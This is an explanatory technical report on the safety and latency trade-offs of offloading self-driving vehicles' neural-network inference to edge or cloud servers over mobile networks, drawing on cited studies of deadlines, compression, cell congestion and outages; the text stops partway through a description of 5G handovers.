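# Safety risks of running self-driving vehicles' neural networks on remote servers over unstable connections

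## The driving loop and the reasons to move inference off the vehicle

Self-driving vehicles rely on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, to recognise their surroundings and choose a path through them. Running a trained network on new data is called inference. Nearly every automated vehicle on the road today runs inference on an onboard computer. The alternative is offloading, in which the vehicle sends sensor data or intermediate results over the mobile network to a remote computer, which runs the neural network and returns the answer. Remote computers can be much more powerful than anything that fits in a car. But a moving car's connection changes from second to second and sometimes drops out, and the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer.

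### How an automated vehicle drives

Driving software works in a loop. It takes a snapshot from the sensors, works out what is in the scene, forecasts how the scene will change, picks a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes. It typically repeats the loop about ten times a second, so a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres per loop.

Cameras record colour, signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance with lasers, and radar uses radio waves to measure both distance and the speed of objects. *Managing Bandwidth* (2024), which argues for moving part of the driving work to the cloud, lists 29 cameras, five lidars and four radar systems on Waymo's fifth-generation robotaxis. It says a typical sensor set produces more than 8 gigabits per second. The software also needs the car's own position. *Edge Computing for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2019) describes a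 satellite receiver paired with an inertial sensor that reports 200 times a second. Satellite signals do not reach into tunnels, so the software also matches lidar measurements against a stored map, which can fix the position to within 10 centimetres.

Perception turns the raw data into a map of the surroundings. Object detectors draw labelled boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each camera image, while other networks find lanes and read traffic lights. Tracking software links the boxes from one image to the next to estimate each object's speed and direction. Prediction uses those tracks to estimate where every road user will be a few seconds later. Planning chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. A mistake early in this chain carries through to the end, so the planner cannot steer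 around a pedestrian the detector missed.

Part of the loop can bypass the neural networks. In the design that Liu and colleagues describe, radar and sonar readings need so little processing that they go straight to the control processor. If the radar detects an obstacle close ahead, its signal overrides the current plan. Other designs instead merge the stages into one large network. The most ambitious of these are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output a driving action, often after generating some written reasoning.

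### Deadlines, edge servers and the cloud

The driving loop starts a new round every 100 milliseconds (ms), but a round can take longer than that to finish because its stages overlap, with prediction working on one image while perception processes the next. The key figure for safety is the response time, which is the time from when the sensors capture the scene to when a usable driving decision is ready. Engineers set a deadline for the response time, after which an answer is no longer useful to the driving loop.

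Studies disagree on the deadline. *TURBO* (Schafhalter, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) allows 150 ms for detecting objects and 250 ms for predicting their motion, and assigns zero value to any answer that misses its deadline, however accurate. It aims for the whole pipeline to react faster than human drivers, who take between 390 ms and 1.2 seconds. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) allows 100 ms for a loop that steers the car directly and 300 ms for a slower tier that only refines the plan.

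Engineers can measure how long a neural network takes on the car's chip and choose one that is fast enough. Running the network on a remote computer adds the time the answer takes to reach the car, which nobody fully controls.

The remote computer may be in a cloud data centre, possibly hundreds of kilometres away, or it may be an edge server, a machine near the mobile network's base stations. Data reaches an edge server sooner. The word "edge" causes some confusion in this literature. Liu and colleagues also use it for the vehicle's own computer, since the car is the outermost point of the system as seen from the data centre. Their architecture also includes a roadside unit, a radio box by the road that exchanges messages with passing vehicles.

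### Networks too large for the car

The technical case for offloading starts with the difference in speed between vehicle and data-centre chips. Schafhalter and colleagues timed a family of object detectors called EfficientDet on two NVIDIA processors. The Jetson Orin uses the same chip as NVIDIA's computer for Volvo and SAIC cars. The H100 is a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks) that can perform more than ten times as many operations per second. The times below are for a single image.

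| Detector | Vehicle chip (ms) | Data-centre GPU (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED1 (small) | 118 | 21 | 5.6 |
| ED2 | 166 | 23 | 7.2 |
| ED4 | 523 | 30 | 17 |
| ED6 | 1,350 | 54 | 25 |
| ED7x (largest) | 2,320 | 91 | 25 |

Preparing the image adds 18 ms for the smallest detector on the vehicle chip, for a total of 136 ms, just inside the 150 ms deadline. The next larger detector misses the deadline. The car can therefore run only the smallest detector in the table, while the data centre could run the largest and still have time left for the network.

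The larger detectors are more accurate. On a standard image collection, the small one scores about 40% and the largest 54% in mean average precision, which rises when boxes overlap real objects of the right class and falls with false alarms. In one street scene from Waymo's public dataset, the small detector finds two nearby vehicles but misses a pedestrian at the side of the road. The largest finds the pedestrian but misplaces the box around a distant vehicle.

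These timings somewhat overstate the remote side's advantage. Schafhalter and colleagues note that compilers, specialised software and compression can make the same detectors run faster, so a car chip can beat 118 ms, and car chips have improved since Orin. The remote side is still clearly faster, though, and its lead grows with model size, which is what matters for the future.

Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, turn the comparison into a condition. Actuation happens in the car in both cases, so it cancels out, and the remote answer comes back first whenever

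network delay < onboard inference time − remote inference time.

The right-hand side is 97 ms for the small detector in the table and more than 2.2 seconds for the largest, which is longer than almost any working connection would need. The model then adds queueing, because images pile up when a chip has not finished one before the next arrives. If images arrive at a rate F and each takes a time t, the effective time becomes t / (1 − F·t). At five images a second, the small detector's onboard time rises from 118 ms to 288 ms and its remote time from 21 ms to 23 ms, so the margin for the network grows from 97 ms to about 264 ms.

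The formula assumes that images arrive at random moments, but a camera delivers them at regular intervals, so the formula overestimates the onboard queue. More seriously, it compares only averages. A remote computer that is faster on average can still be much slower than the onboard one for the slowest 1% of requests, and a car sending ten requests a second encounters one of these about every ten seconds. The condition shows that distance alone does not rule out the remote computer, but it does not establish that depending on one is safe.

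Vision-language-action models need far more computation than compact networks that also map sensor data directly to a driving plan. Parsa and colleagues estimate that one pass takes about 60 trillion operations for such a model and 1.7 trillion for a compact network. Chip makers rate their hardware in TOPS, trillions of simple operations per second. At ten passes a second, with two simple operations for each operation in those estimates and a chip that sustains about 40% of its rated speed, the large model needs 3,000 TOPS and the compact one needs 85. Current car processors can handle the compact network, but most cannot handle the large model. Even on 2025 data-centre hardware, Parsa and colleagues estimate that inference alone would take 153 ms for the large model. They do not expect it to fit a 100 ms loop before about 2027, though a more compact number format or a different way of generating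 the path would bring that forward.

### Cost and energy

One reason to move inference off the vehicle is the price of onboard hardware. Parsa and colleagues estimate that it costs up to $8,500 per vehicle per year to run a vision-language-action model, compared with $400 for the compact network. The average private car is also parked for about 95% of the day, so this hardware would sit idle most of the time.

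Remote computers are cheaper because vehicles can share them. New York City has about 2.2 million registered vehicles. If a tenth of them were automated and a twentieth of those were driving at any one time, onboard inference would need 220,000 expensive computers, while a shared pool would have to serve 11,000 cars. But the pool has to be large enough for the evening rush, because cars do not go out at random times. Parsa and colleagues assume constant utilisation and acknowledge that the busiest places may see three to five times the average load.

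*Managing Bandwidth* estimates that remote inference costs $3.88 per hour of driving ($2.49 to rent an H100 and $1.39 for mobile data). It compares this with buying the H100 for about $40,000, more than the $30,000 it gives for a new Tesla. An American who drives an hour a day would take 28 years to spend the purchase price of an H100 on remote inference, while a ride-hailing car, which is on the road about 59% of the time, would take two years.

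That sum uses a low data price, corresponding to the cheapest tenth of countries. At the American consumer price in the same paper, $16.88 for an hour at 50 megabits per second, the total is about $19 an hour. The private car then breaks even in under six years and the ride-hailing car in about five months. According to the paper, fleet operators would probably pay much less than consumers, and cars could use the remote computer only where driving is hard, such as in bad weather or on crowded streets. Still, remote computing makes more financial sense for private cars, which sit idle, and the companies that run driverless cars today mostly run busy fleets.

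Operators can also update a model in a data centre overnight, whereas a better onboard computer would take a long time to reach most cars on American roads. These cars are 12.5 years old on average, and owners bring in only 52 to 64% of recalled vehicles even though the repair is free.

Power is another reason to offload inference, because an onboard computer draws on the battery that moves the car and produces heat that must be removed. Parsa and colleagues list 700 watts for an H100 and 1,400 watts for its 2025 successor, excluding cooling. Sharma and colleagues write that onboard inference can take a substantial share of a vehicle's power and force a recharge every four to six hours, a figure they take from earlier work. Offloading moves most of this energy use to a building with a grid connection, though the car still uses some energy to compress and transmit its data. Parsa and colleagues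 leave energy out of their cost comparison and estimate that including it would add 5 to 12% to the cloud's cost.

The cost case is weakest on backup. A car that may lose its connection needs some way to drive without it, and Parsa and colleagues state that their most favourable comparisons leave out the hardware for this. If the $400 computer is a good enough backup, most of the saving remains, but the remote model only adds accuracy to a car that already drives acceptably. If it is not, the car is unsafe whenever the network fails, and the price of the remote model hardly matters. *Managing Bandwidth* explicitly takes the first position. It answers concerns about unreliable networks by arguing that robotaxis already drive safely enough on their own and that the cloud should only improve on that.

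### Who runs driving networks remotely today

Waymo, the largest commercial operator, keeps inference on the vehicle. Its *A look under our trunk* (2026) states that the system "operates entirely onboard" and describes more than 1,000 TOPS from the company's own chips alone, cooling tied into the vehicle's liquid system, and two halves that normally share the work, either of which can take over from the other. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*. Sharma and colleagues name Tesla as another company that relies on onboard inference.

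These companies also have large models, but they keep them in the data centre and use them to train smaller ones for the car. In this process, called distillation, the small network learns from examples or outputs that the large one produces. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this procedure, along with a separate onboard layer that checks each path the main model proposes. NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for using a large reasoning AV model* (2026) recommends using Alpamayo the same way. Alpamayo is the company's 10-billion-parameter driving model and a close relative of the one behind Parsa and colleagues' estimates. Distillation is the main alternative to offloading, and it weakens the argument from the $8,500 figure, because a manufacturer that can distil the large model doesn't have to buy onboard hardware for it. *Managing Bandwidth* argues that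 compression usually reduces accuracy and that even a compressed model may be too slow for a car. The disagreement depends on how much accuracy a good distilled driving model loses, and manufacturers publish little about that.

Robotaxis do use the mobile network to get help from people. When the software cannot decide how to proceed, such as at a construction site, it sends a request to a remote worker, who answers a question or suggests a route. The software can reject this advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 ms to staff in the United States and 250 ms to staff abroad, with around 70 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 at the time. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but that Waymo had never used this on the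 road in its American operations.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven American companies it covered rely on help from remote staff. Only Tesla told the senator that its remote staff may drive the car, at up to 10 mph. Motional reported delays of 300 ms from the vehicle to its staff and 80 ms in the other direction. Delays of this size are tolerable for advice to a car that is waiting or moving slowly, but together they would take nearly four times as long as a 100 ms driving loop.

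The Chinese government promotes a different division of labour. In July 2024 it chose 20 cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing, to pilot "vehicle-road-cloud integration", which Yicai's *China Rolls Out Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Trials Across 20 Cities* describes as linking smart cars with roadside perception and cloud control. A nearby computer detects objects in data from cameras, lidars and radars mounted on roadside poles. A roadside unit or base station then sends vehicles a short message with each object's position and speed, according to the market researcher GII's *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration C-V2X Industry*.

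Neural networks outside the vehicle therefore contribute to driving on Chinese public roads, but they process roadside sensor data, and the car's own perception stays on board. Most of the functions are warnings. The Nanjing municipal government's three-year plan, *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划*, lists alerts for blind spots, intersection collisions and running a red light. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that ten functions are ready for wide use across the pilot cities, including traffic-signal information and cooperative emergency collision avoidance, which is closer to controlling the brakes than the others. Shanghai offers a connected-vehicle service to production cars on its expressways, according to the city working group's *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告* (2026). A car that loses such a message misses a warning but keeps driving with its own sensors, which is a much milder failure than losing the output of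 its own object detector.

Uptake by car makers is slow. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports a national target of at least one production model using vehicle-road-cloud data by the end of 2026. In the same article, a supplier says its system delivers shared perception within 50 ms and cooperative decisions within 100 ms in several pilot cities, but these vendor figures don't show how long the slowest cases take. Huanqiu's *融通车路城 智绘新图景* (2026) reports that China Mobile, the state-owned carrier, described further uses at an industry forum in April 2026: newly built cars that drive themselves off the production line, and automated vehicles in mixed traffic at ports. Remote computing is easier in factories and ports because one operator can control both the traffic and the radio coverage.

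SoftBank, the Japanese mobile carrier, comes closest to offloading in the strict sense. It is building edge servers that handle radio traffic and run neural networks on the same hardware. SoftBank (2024) announced a model for these servers that interprets traffic scenes and supports automated vehicles from outside, with a trial from October 2024 on a university campus in Fujisawa. According to TechInformed's *SoftBank unveils new AI to help autonomous vehicles navigate traffic safely*, SoftBank aims for the model to instruct vehicles directly. Schafhalter and colleagues have also tested remote inference on public roads, driving a car with cameras and a mobile hotspot along highways and neighbourhood streets while a cloud server processed its images.

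In the campus trial that SoftBank (2025) described in March, engineers simulated a malfunction of the onboard driving system while the vehicle was in a curve. The vehicle sent video from its front camera over 5G to the edge server, where a perception model detected obstacles and the state of the road surface, and the vehicle came to a safe stop. The remote model served as a backup for the car's computer, whereas *Managing Bandwidth* proposes using the car's computer as a backup for the network. A remote backup has to work when the onboard system has already failed and the car depends entirely on the mobile connection.

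## What is sent and where the time goes

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before it. The vehicle can run the first layers itself, send the intermediate result over the mobile network, and leave the remaining layers to the remote computer. Engineers call the place where they divide the layers the split point. A later split point reduces the data sent over the uplink, the direction from vehicle to network, but leaves more of the work to the vehicle.

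### Split points

Parsa and colleagues compare three splits. In the first, the vehicle only compresses its sensor data and uploads it. They assume six cameras, a lidar and a radar, which together need 50 to 200 megabits per second (Mbps) after compression. In the second, the vehicle runs the first part of the network, the vision backbone, and uploads the result. The backbone turns each image into features, which are grids of numbers that describe shapes and textures. In the third, the vehicle also runs the encoder, which combines the features into one representation of the scene, and uploads a compact summary known as scene queries. The table shows the upload rates they use in their calculations and the computing power needed in the vehicle.

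| What the vehicle sends | Upload (Mbps) | Onboard computing, compact network (TOPS) | Onboard computing, vision-language-action model (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensor data | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Features | 25 | 16 | 550 |
| Scene queries | 3 | 82 | 2,900 |
| Nothing (all onboard) | 0 | 85 | 3,000 |

Sending scene queries uses little bandwidth but saves almost no hardware in the car. With a large vision-language-action model, the car would still need 2,900 of the 3,000 TOPS, nearly three times what Waymo describes for its own chips. Parsa and colleagues favour sending features as the most robust compromise, though the car would still need a powerful computer with 550 TOPS. For the compact neural network, the choice of what to send hardly matters because a current car processor can run the whole network.

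A vehicle could also do all its own perception and upload only object tracks, a list of the road users it has detected with their positions and speeds. Parsa and colleagues do not model this option, but a standard European message for sharing detections between vehicles indicates the upload size. *Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using V2X Communication* (Hawlader, Robinet and colleagues) lists each object in the message at 32 bytes, so sending fifty objects ten times a second takes about 0.13 Mbps. Almost any connection can carry that, but any mistakes the car's own detector makes will carry over to the remote planner.

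The server's reply is small in every case, and Parsa and colleagues allow 1 Mbps for it. Mobile operators build their networks mainly for downloads such as video, so a car that offloads its perception puts most of its load on the uplink, which has less capacity.

### Compressed video

Hawlader, Robinet and Frank (2024), of the University of Luxembourg, tested both video and features in *Leveraging the edge and cloud for V2X-based real-time object detection*. They trained object detectors of several sizes on images from a driving simulator. They ran the smallest on an onboard chip and the largest, which takes images with four times as many pixels, on a data-centre GPU. They measured computing times on real hardware and simulated the 5G network between the two. Their target was 50 ms per image. The table gives the total delay and the average precision for pedestrians.

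| Where the detector ran and how the image was sent | Image size (kB) | Total delay (ms) | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard, small detector | – | 19.5 | 0.30 |
| Cloud, uncompressed | 4,920 | 521.7 | 0.81 |
| Cloud, JPEG, high quality | 604 | 74.5 | 0.80 |
| Cloud, JPEG, medium quality | 126 | 40.7 | 0.65 |
| Cloud, H.265 video, medium quality | 11.2 | 30.2 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, H.265 video, low quality | 4.7 | 28.7 | 0.51 |
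| Cloud, H.265 video, very low quality | 0.7 | 27.8 | 0.03 |

Without compression, offloading takes ten times as long as the target allows. With medium-quality video, it takes 30 ms and detects pedestrians far better than the small onboard detector. Compressing further saves almost no time, because computing already accounts for most of the delay, and it seriously harms detection. Pedestrian detection degrades first because pedestrians cover few pixels. Between medium and low quality, the score for pedestrians fell from 0.69 to 0.51, while the score for vehicles fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. A system that lowered its video quality to cope with a weak signal could therefore keep a good average score while detecting pedestrians much less reliably.

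H.265 compresses video by sending mostly the changes since the previous image. Each image therefore depends on earlier ones, and a lost packet can spoil several images in a row until the next complete image arrives. This hardly mattered in the simulation, which lost one packet in 10,000.

The simulated network was also easier to use than a real one in other ways. It had one base station, one stationary car and an average capacity of 114 Mbps. A packet took 0.43 ms to reach the edge server and only 0.45 ms to reach the cloud, as if the cloud were nearby. Hawlader, Robinet and Frank acknowledge that the stationary car is a limitation and leave movement, congestion and handovers (the transfer of a connection from one base station to the next) to future work. They also write that a vehicle still needs local perception as a fallback when the connection is bad. Their results are good evidence of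 how compression affects detection, but only weak evidence of how long a moving car would wait.

### Features over a real network

For the feature experiment, Hawlader and colleagues in Luxembourg drove a route of about 4 km on public roads, served by twelve commercial 4G and 5G base stations, with upload speeds between 25 and 35 Mbps. The remote server was at the university, in the same area. The model, BEVFormer, combines six camera images into one bird's-eye view and detects objects all around the car. It took 673 ms per round on the vehicle chip, and 194 ms after the group optimised it and stored its numbers with 8 bits instead of 32.

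To offload it, the group cut the network after one of its first five layers and compressed the features in three steps. They stored each number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, replaced the most extreme tenth of values at either end with a fixed limit, and applied ordinary lossless file compression. For a cut after the first layer at 32 bits, this reduced the upload from 520 to 10.5 Mbps. (The paper also gives the original size as 52 megabytes, which would be 4,160 Mbps at ten rounds a second, so one of its units must be wrong. The measured upload times fit the 10.5 Mbps.)

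Accuracy was measured on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines average precision with errors in each object's position, size, direction and speed.

| Split | Bits per number | Upload (Mbps) | Total delay (ms) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, all onboard | 8 | – | 199 | 0.51 |
| After layer 1 | 32 | 10.5 | 129 | 0.52 |
| After layer 1 | 16 | 9.0 | 109 | 0.51 |
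| After layer 2 | 16 | 6.6 | 85 | 0.49 |
| After layer 1 | 8 | 8.4 | 74 | 0.47 |
| After layer 5 | 8 | 4.1 | 62 | 0.43 |

In the 85 ms version, the car spends 19 ms on the first two layers and the compression, the upload takes 39 ms, the remote computer takes 19 ms to unpack the features and finish the detection, and the result takes 8 ms to return. More than half of the delay is network time, even though the server is in the same part of town.

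None of the offloaded versions that finish within 100 ms is as accurate as the onboard one. The car and the remote computer run the same model, so the benefit of offloading here is speed, and detection becomes slightly less accurate. In the video experiment, the remote computer ran a larger model and accuracy improved.

These delays are averages. The route passed twelve base stations, so the drives probably included some handovers, but Hawlader and colleagues give only means and standard deviations for the upload, which reveal little about the slowest uploads. They sent the features with a protocol that does not resend lost data, but report no loss rate for these uploads. Two sets of upload times in the paper also disagree. For 8-bit features after layer 1, one gives a median of 52 ms and the other an average of 34 ms.

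### Changing the split as the bandwidth changes

With a fixed split, engineers must choose between an accurate version that is late whenever the signal weakens and a fast one that gives up accuracy even when the connection is good. In *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hawlader, Meireles and colleagues (2026) let the vehicle choose again in every round of the driving loop. The software lists all fifteen combinations of split layer and precision from most to least accurate. In each round it estimates the available bandwidth, then goes down the list, adding up the onboard, upload, cloud and return times for each combination. It takes the first combination that meets the deadline, or the fastest if none does.

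The test used a bandwidth recording from a car driving through Porto on a commercial 5G network for 654 seconds. The upload speed averaged 25.8 Mbps, with a standard deviation of 12.1 Mbps. With a 100 ms deadline and the full bandwidth, the software chose one of the two most accurate combinations almost 70% of the time. Its detection score came within 5% of the best fixed version's and was about 15% higher than the fastest fixed version's. It missed no more deadlines than the fastest version. With half the bandwidth, its advantage over the fastest version shrank to 10%. With a 250 ms deadline, the advantage rose to 20%, close to the maximum possible, since the best version scores 0.52 and the fastest 0.43. With a 50 ms deadline, it almost vanished because nearly everything except the fastest version was too slow.

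According to the stage times in the paper, the most accurate version needs an upload speed of about 28 Mbps to meet a 100 ms deadline, and the fastest needs about 6 Mbps. Below about 6 Mbps, every combination misses the deadline. The software still sends the fastest one, so the vehicle gets its answer late. The design has no onboard model to take over. Schafhalter and colleagues address a broader version of this problem, in which the car also decides how to divide its bandwidth.

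Hawlader, Meireles and colleagues assume that the vehicle has a reliable estimate of its bandwidth and do not say how it would get one. That is a big assumption, since the estimate has to hold for the next tenth of a second. Their recording has one value per second, so it cannot show a 300 ms pause, which is long enough to lose three rounds. In this test, they also calculated upload times instead of measuring them, dividing the amount of data by the recorded bandwidth, which leaves out lost packets and sudden waits. The 20% gain is therefore a fair estimate of what the method adds on a working connection, but the test gives little information about a failing one.

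### The latency budget

Parsa and colleagues first set a total time for the same round trip, then work out how much of it the network may use. They divide the trip into nine parts. They treat the parts that take about the same time in every round as fixed and model the others as random.

| Part of the trip | Typical time (ms) | Fixed or random |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: camera exposure, lidar scan, matching timestamps | 5 | Fixed |
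| Encoding: compressing the data or running the first layers onboard | up to 12 | Fixed |
| Waiting for a turn on the uplink | 0 to more than 50 | Random |
| Radio transmission, including repeats after errors | 0.1 to 4 | Random |
| Travel from the base station to the edge server | 0.5 to 10 | Random |
| Waiting for a free GPU | 0 to 5 | Random |
| Inference (with features as input) | 1 (compact network) to 145 (vision-language-action model) | Fixed |
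| Return of the answer | 1 to 2 | Random |
| Actuation: safety checks and commands to steering and brakes | 3 | Fixed |

The fixed parts come off the budget first, and the random parts have to fit into whatever remains:

time left = budget − (sensing + encoding + inference + actuation)

When the vehicle uploads features, the fixed parts of the delay take about 16 ms for the compact network, 73 ms for a vision-language model (a mid-sized class that adds reasoning in words to the driving task), and 160 ms for a vision-language-action model. A 100 ms budget therefore leaves about 84 ms for the random parts with the compact network and 27 ms with the vision-language model. With the vision-language-action model, the fixed parts alone exceed the budget by about 60 ms.

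Parsa and colleagues give the reactive tier, the loop that directly steers the car, a budget of 100 ms because the software plans ten times a second. The slower deliberative tier gets 300 ms, but only if an onboard controller runs the 100 ms loop without the network. They write that the cloud is then a planning aid that is not safety-critical.

They also limit how often the random parts may overrun:

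probability(random delays > time left) ≤ 1 in 100,000

At ten requests a second, the limit allows one late answer in about 2.8 hours of driving. It restricts how often answers are late, but not whether late answers come in a row.

To check a scenario against the limit, Parsa and colleagues model each random part of the delay as a minimum plus an exponentially distributed extra, so longer delays quickly become very rare. They also assume the parts are independent, so a slow uplink does not make a slow downlink more likely. Both assumptions simplify the mathematics but are optimistic for a moving car, because a weak signal usually affects both directions at once.

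Another problem is that the model's radio transmission time does not depend on how much data the vehicle sends. At 25 Mbps and ten requests a second, each request carries 2.5 megabits. Even if the vehicle had a whole 5G cell to itself, with the 250 Mbps that Parsa and colleagues assume, sending this would take 10 ms, and compressed sensor data would take 40 ms. None of the nine parts seems to include this time. In the Luxembourg drives, uploading less than half as much data took 29 to 66 ms. At the average speed in the Porto recording, 2.5 megabits would take 97 ms, which is nearly the whole reactive budget. However, the Luxembourg group compressed its features to between 4 and 11 Mbps, so 25 Mbps may be more than a well-designed system needs.

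### Why delay jumps when a cell fills up

A base station divides its capacity among all the vehicles and phones in its cell. Parsa and colleagues describe the wait for a turn with a standard formula from queueing theory:

load = number of vehicles × upload rate per vehicle / cell capacity

average wait = (data per request / cell capacity) × load / (1 − load)

The last fraction causes the jump. It equals 1 at half load, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. A delayed request soon finds spare capacity in a half-empty cell, but a nearly full cell has almost none, so each delay pushes back the requests behind it. Vehicles that transmit at the same time also interfere with each other, which lowers the cell's capacity as it fills and makes the rise steeper.

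The rare long waits grow much sooner than the average wait. Parsa and colleagues give a second formula for them, and the table shows the results of both formulas for a cell with 5G-Advanced, the current upgrade of 5G. The results use their values of 700 Mbps per cell and 25 Mbps per vehicle. They leave out interference, which would make the waits longer.

| Vehicles in the cell | Load | Average wait (ms) | Wait exceeded at most once in 100,000 requests (ms) |
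|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 0.8 | 43 |
| 10 | 36% | 2 | 61 |
| 14 | 50% | 4 | 82 |
| 20 | 71% | 9 | 155 |
| 25 | 89% | 30 | 454 |

The cell has enough bandwidth for about 27 vehicles. But the compact network has only 84 ms to spare for random delays, and at around 14 vehicles the rare long waits use up all of it, even though the average wait is only 4 ms. An operator who watched only averages would see no problem until the cell held almost twice as many vehicles as it could safely serve. The mid-sized model has 27 ms to spare and would fail with as few as five vehicles in the cell.

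Like the formula for the onboard queue, this one assumes random arrivals, so real waits in a steady cell may be shorter. It also assumes that capacity stays constant and that only cars use the cell, and real waits may be longer where either assumption fails.

The remote computer also has a queue. The operator can reduce the rare waits there by buying spare capacity, and Parsa and colleagues estimate that 15 to 25% more GPUs than the average load requires would keep waits within the limit at typical sites. A driver cannot buy spare radio capacity, and the operator can add it only with more spectrum or more base stations.

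### The New York study

Parsa and colleagues applied their model to New York City, where the 2.2 million registered vehicles would share about 10,000 cell sites. They modelled 1,296 combinations of three generations of mobile network (5G, 5G-Advanced and 6G), three classes of driving model, three split points, eight shares of automated vehicles (from 0.1% to 100%) and six levels of use (from 5% to 100% of the vehicles being on the road at once).

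The uplink alone rules out 312 of the combinations. If a tenth of the city's vehicles were automated and 45% of those were driving at once, each cell would hold about ten. Uploading their features would take 250 Mbps, the full uplink capacity of a 5G cell before interference. With that share driving, 5G can support feature uploads from at most about 9% of the city's vehicles, and uploads of compressed sensor data from only about 2%. These are averages across the city, and Parsa and colleagues warn that a combination that works on average can still fail on a busy Manhattan street or at rush hour.

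Of the 1,296 combinations, 487 fit the reactive budget in 2026 and 903 fit the deliberative one. The results differ sharply between the model classes, which have 432 combinations each.

| Model class | Fits 100 ms in 2026 | Fits 100 ms in 2030 | Fits 300 ms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact network | 283 | about 283 | 307 |
| Vision-language model | 204 | 237 | 303 |
| Vision-language-action model | 0 | 204 | 293 |
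| All | 487 | about 724 | 903 |

The 1,296 combinations are not equally likely, so 487 out of 1,296 does not mean a 38% chance that remote driving would work. A third of them use 6G, with values that Parsa and colleagues take from international targets and describe as aspirational. Some assume that every car in the city is automated and on the road at once. The counts are useful for comparing model classes and budgets, but they give little indication of how many real streets could support remote driving in 2026.

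The zero for vision-language-action models is unrelated to the network connection. These models produce their output in small pieces called tokens. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo, the first tokens form a short text reasoning about the scene, and the path comes next. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a separate part of the model, the action decoder, that generates the steering and acceleration for the next moments.

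Parsa and colleagues assume that the model generates its output one piece at a time and that the GPU rereads the model's stored numbers from memory for each piece. Sixteen reasoning tokens at 15.6 gigabytes each and 17 path steps at 22.9 gigabytes each add up to about 640 gigabytes. The fastest data-centre GPU of 2025 reads about 5,600 gigabytes a second in practice, so this takes 114 of the 153 ms they estimate for the whole inference. In their measurements, generating the output accounted for about 80% of the time but only 3% of the arithmetic. Adding GPUs does not help because each piece has to wait for the one before, but faster memory does, and it is the main reason for their forecast of 2027 at the earliest. With ten vehicles in the cell, they expect these models to fit the reactive budget around 2028 with 6G, and not at all with 5G-Advanced in the years they studied.

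Parsa and colleagues call their figure a conservative upper limit, and newer work supports this. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time per round for Alpamayo 1.5 on a single workstation GPU from 717 to 151 ms. About three quarters of the camera images in each round were already in the previous one, so Li and colleagues kept the earlier results and processed only the new images. A small helper model drafts several reasoning tokens at once and the large model checks them together, which cut the reasoning time from 272 to 58 ms. This version of Alpamayo starts from a random path and refines the whole of it in eight steps instead of building it piece by piece, and four of the steps could reuse earlier results. The predicted paths became slightly less accurate on one measure, by about 8 cm, and more accurate on another.

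The model takes 151 ms, which is still over the 100 ms budget before any network delay. But Li and colleagues ran it on the class of GPU that Parsa and colleagues priced as the onboard computer for a vision-language-action model, and a data-centre GPU with faster memory should take less time. So the zero in the table is probably out of date for the best software. The same speed-up helps onboard computing just as much, because it brings a large model closer to running in the car without a network.

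One of the shortcuts, reusing results from earlier images, would also be less reliable on a remote computer, because it works only while images keep arriving at the same server. After a gap in the connection or a change of edge server, the server would have to process the whole set of images again, so its first answer would be slower than usual.

### Feasible while connected

None of the nine parts of the latency budget covers a handover or a loss of coverage. The random delays all assume that the vehicle is connected and waiting its turn to use the connection. Parsa and colleagues list a reliability of 99.999% for 5G among their inputs, but do not use it in the latency equations. In their review of earlier research, they mention schedulers that reduce handover delay and methods that send data over several links to mask outages (periods when no data gets through), but they include neither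 in the model. Their feasibility results therefore apply only while the vehicle is connected.

Even short gaps in the connection would change the result. The limit of one late answer in 100,000 allows ten late answers in about 28 hours of driving, and a one-second outage makes ten answers late or lost. A car that lost its connection for one second a day, in a tunnel or at the edge of a cell, would therefore exceed the limit however much it drove, even with fast GPUs and empty cells.

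The paper's limitations section does not mention outages. It covers future model designs, the uncertain 6G values, the constant level of use, energy costs, the model of GPU speed and the forecast of GPU progress. The constant level of use comes closest because it understates crowding, but a crowded cell slows data down rather than stopping it as an outage does.

In their policy recommendations, Parsa and colleagues name network outages, edge-site failures and sudden delays as dangers that the American safety guidelines do not yet cover, and they call for a mandatory fallback in the vehicle. They would accept either a compact network that runs entirely onboard or, as a minimum, a split that uploads only scene queries. The compact network would keep working in a tunnel. The scene-query split needs only 3 Mbps, so it would work over a weak signal, but its last layers run on the remote computer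 and it would produce no driving decision during an outage.

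## Handovers, tunnels and coverage gaps

A moving car loses its connection in two main ways. The data stops for a moment each time the car switches from one cell to the next. Less often, the car enters a place that no base station reaches, such as a tunnel without antennas, and the data stops until it comes out. In areas of weak coverage, the car stays connected, but some uploads take seconds to arrive.

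### How a handover works

In 4G and 5G, the car's modem measures the signals and the network decides when to switch cells. *Look Before Switch* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard 5G procedure and proposes a faster one.

1. The current base station tells the modem which conditions to look for. The modem keeps measuring the strength of its own cell and the neighbouring ones.
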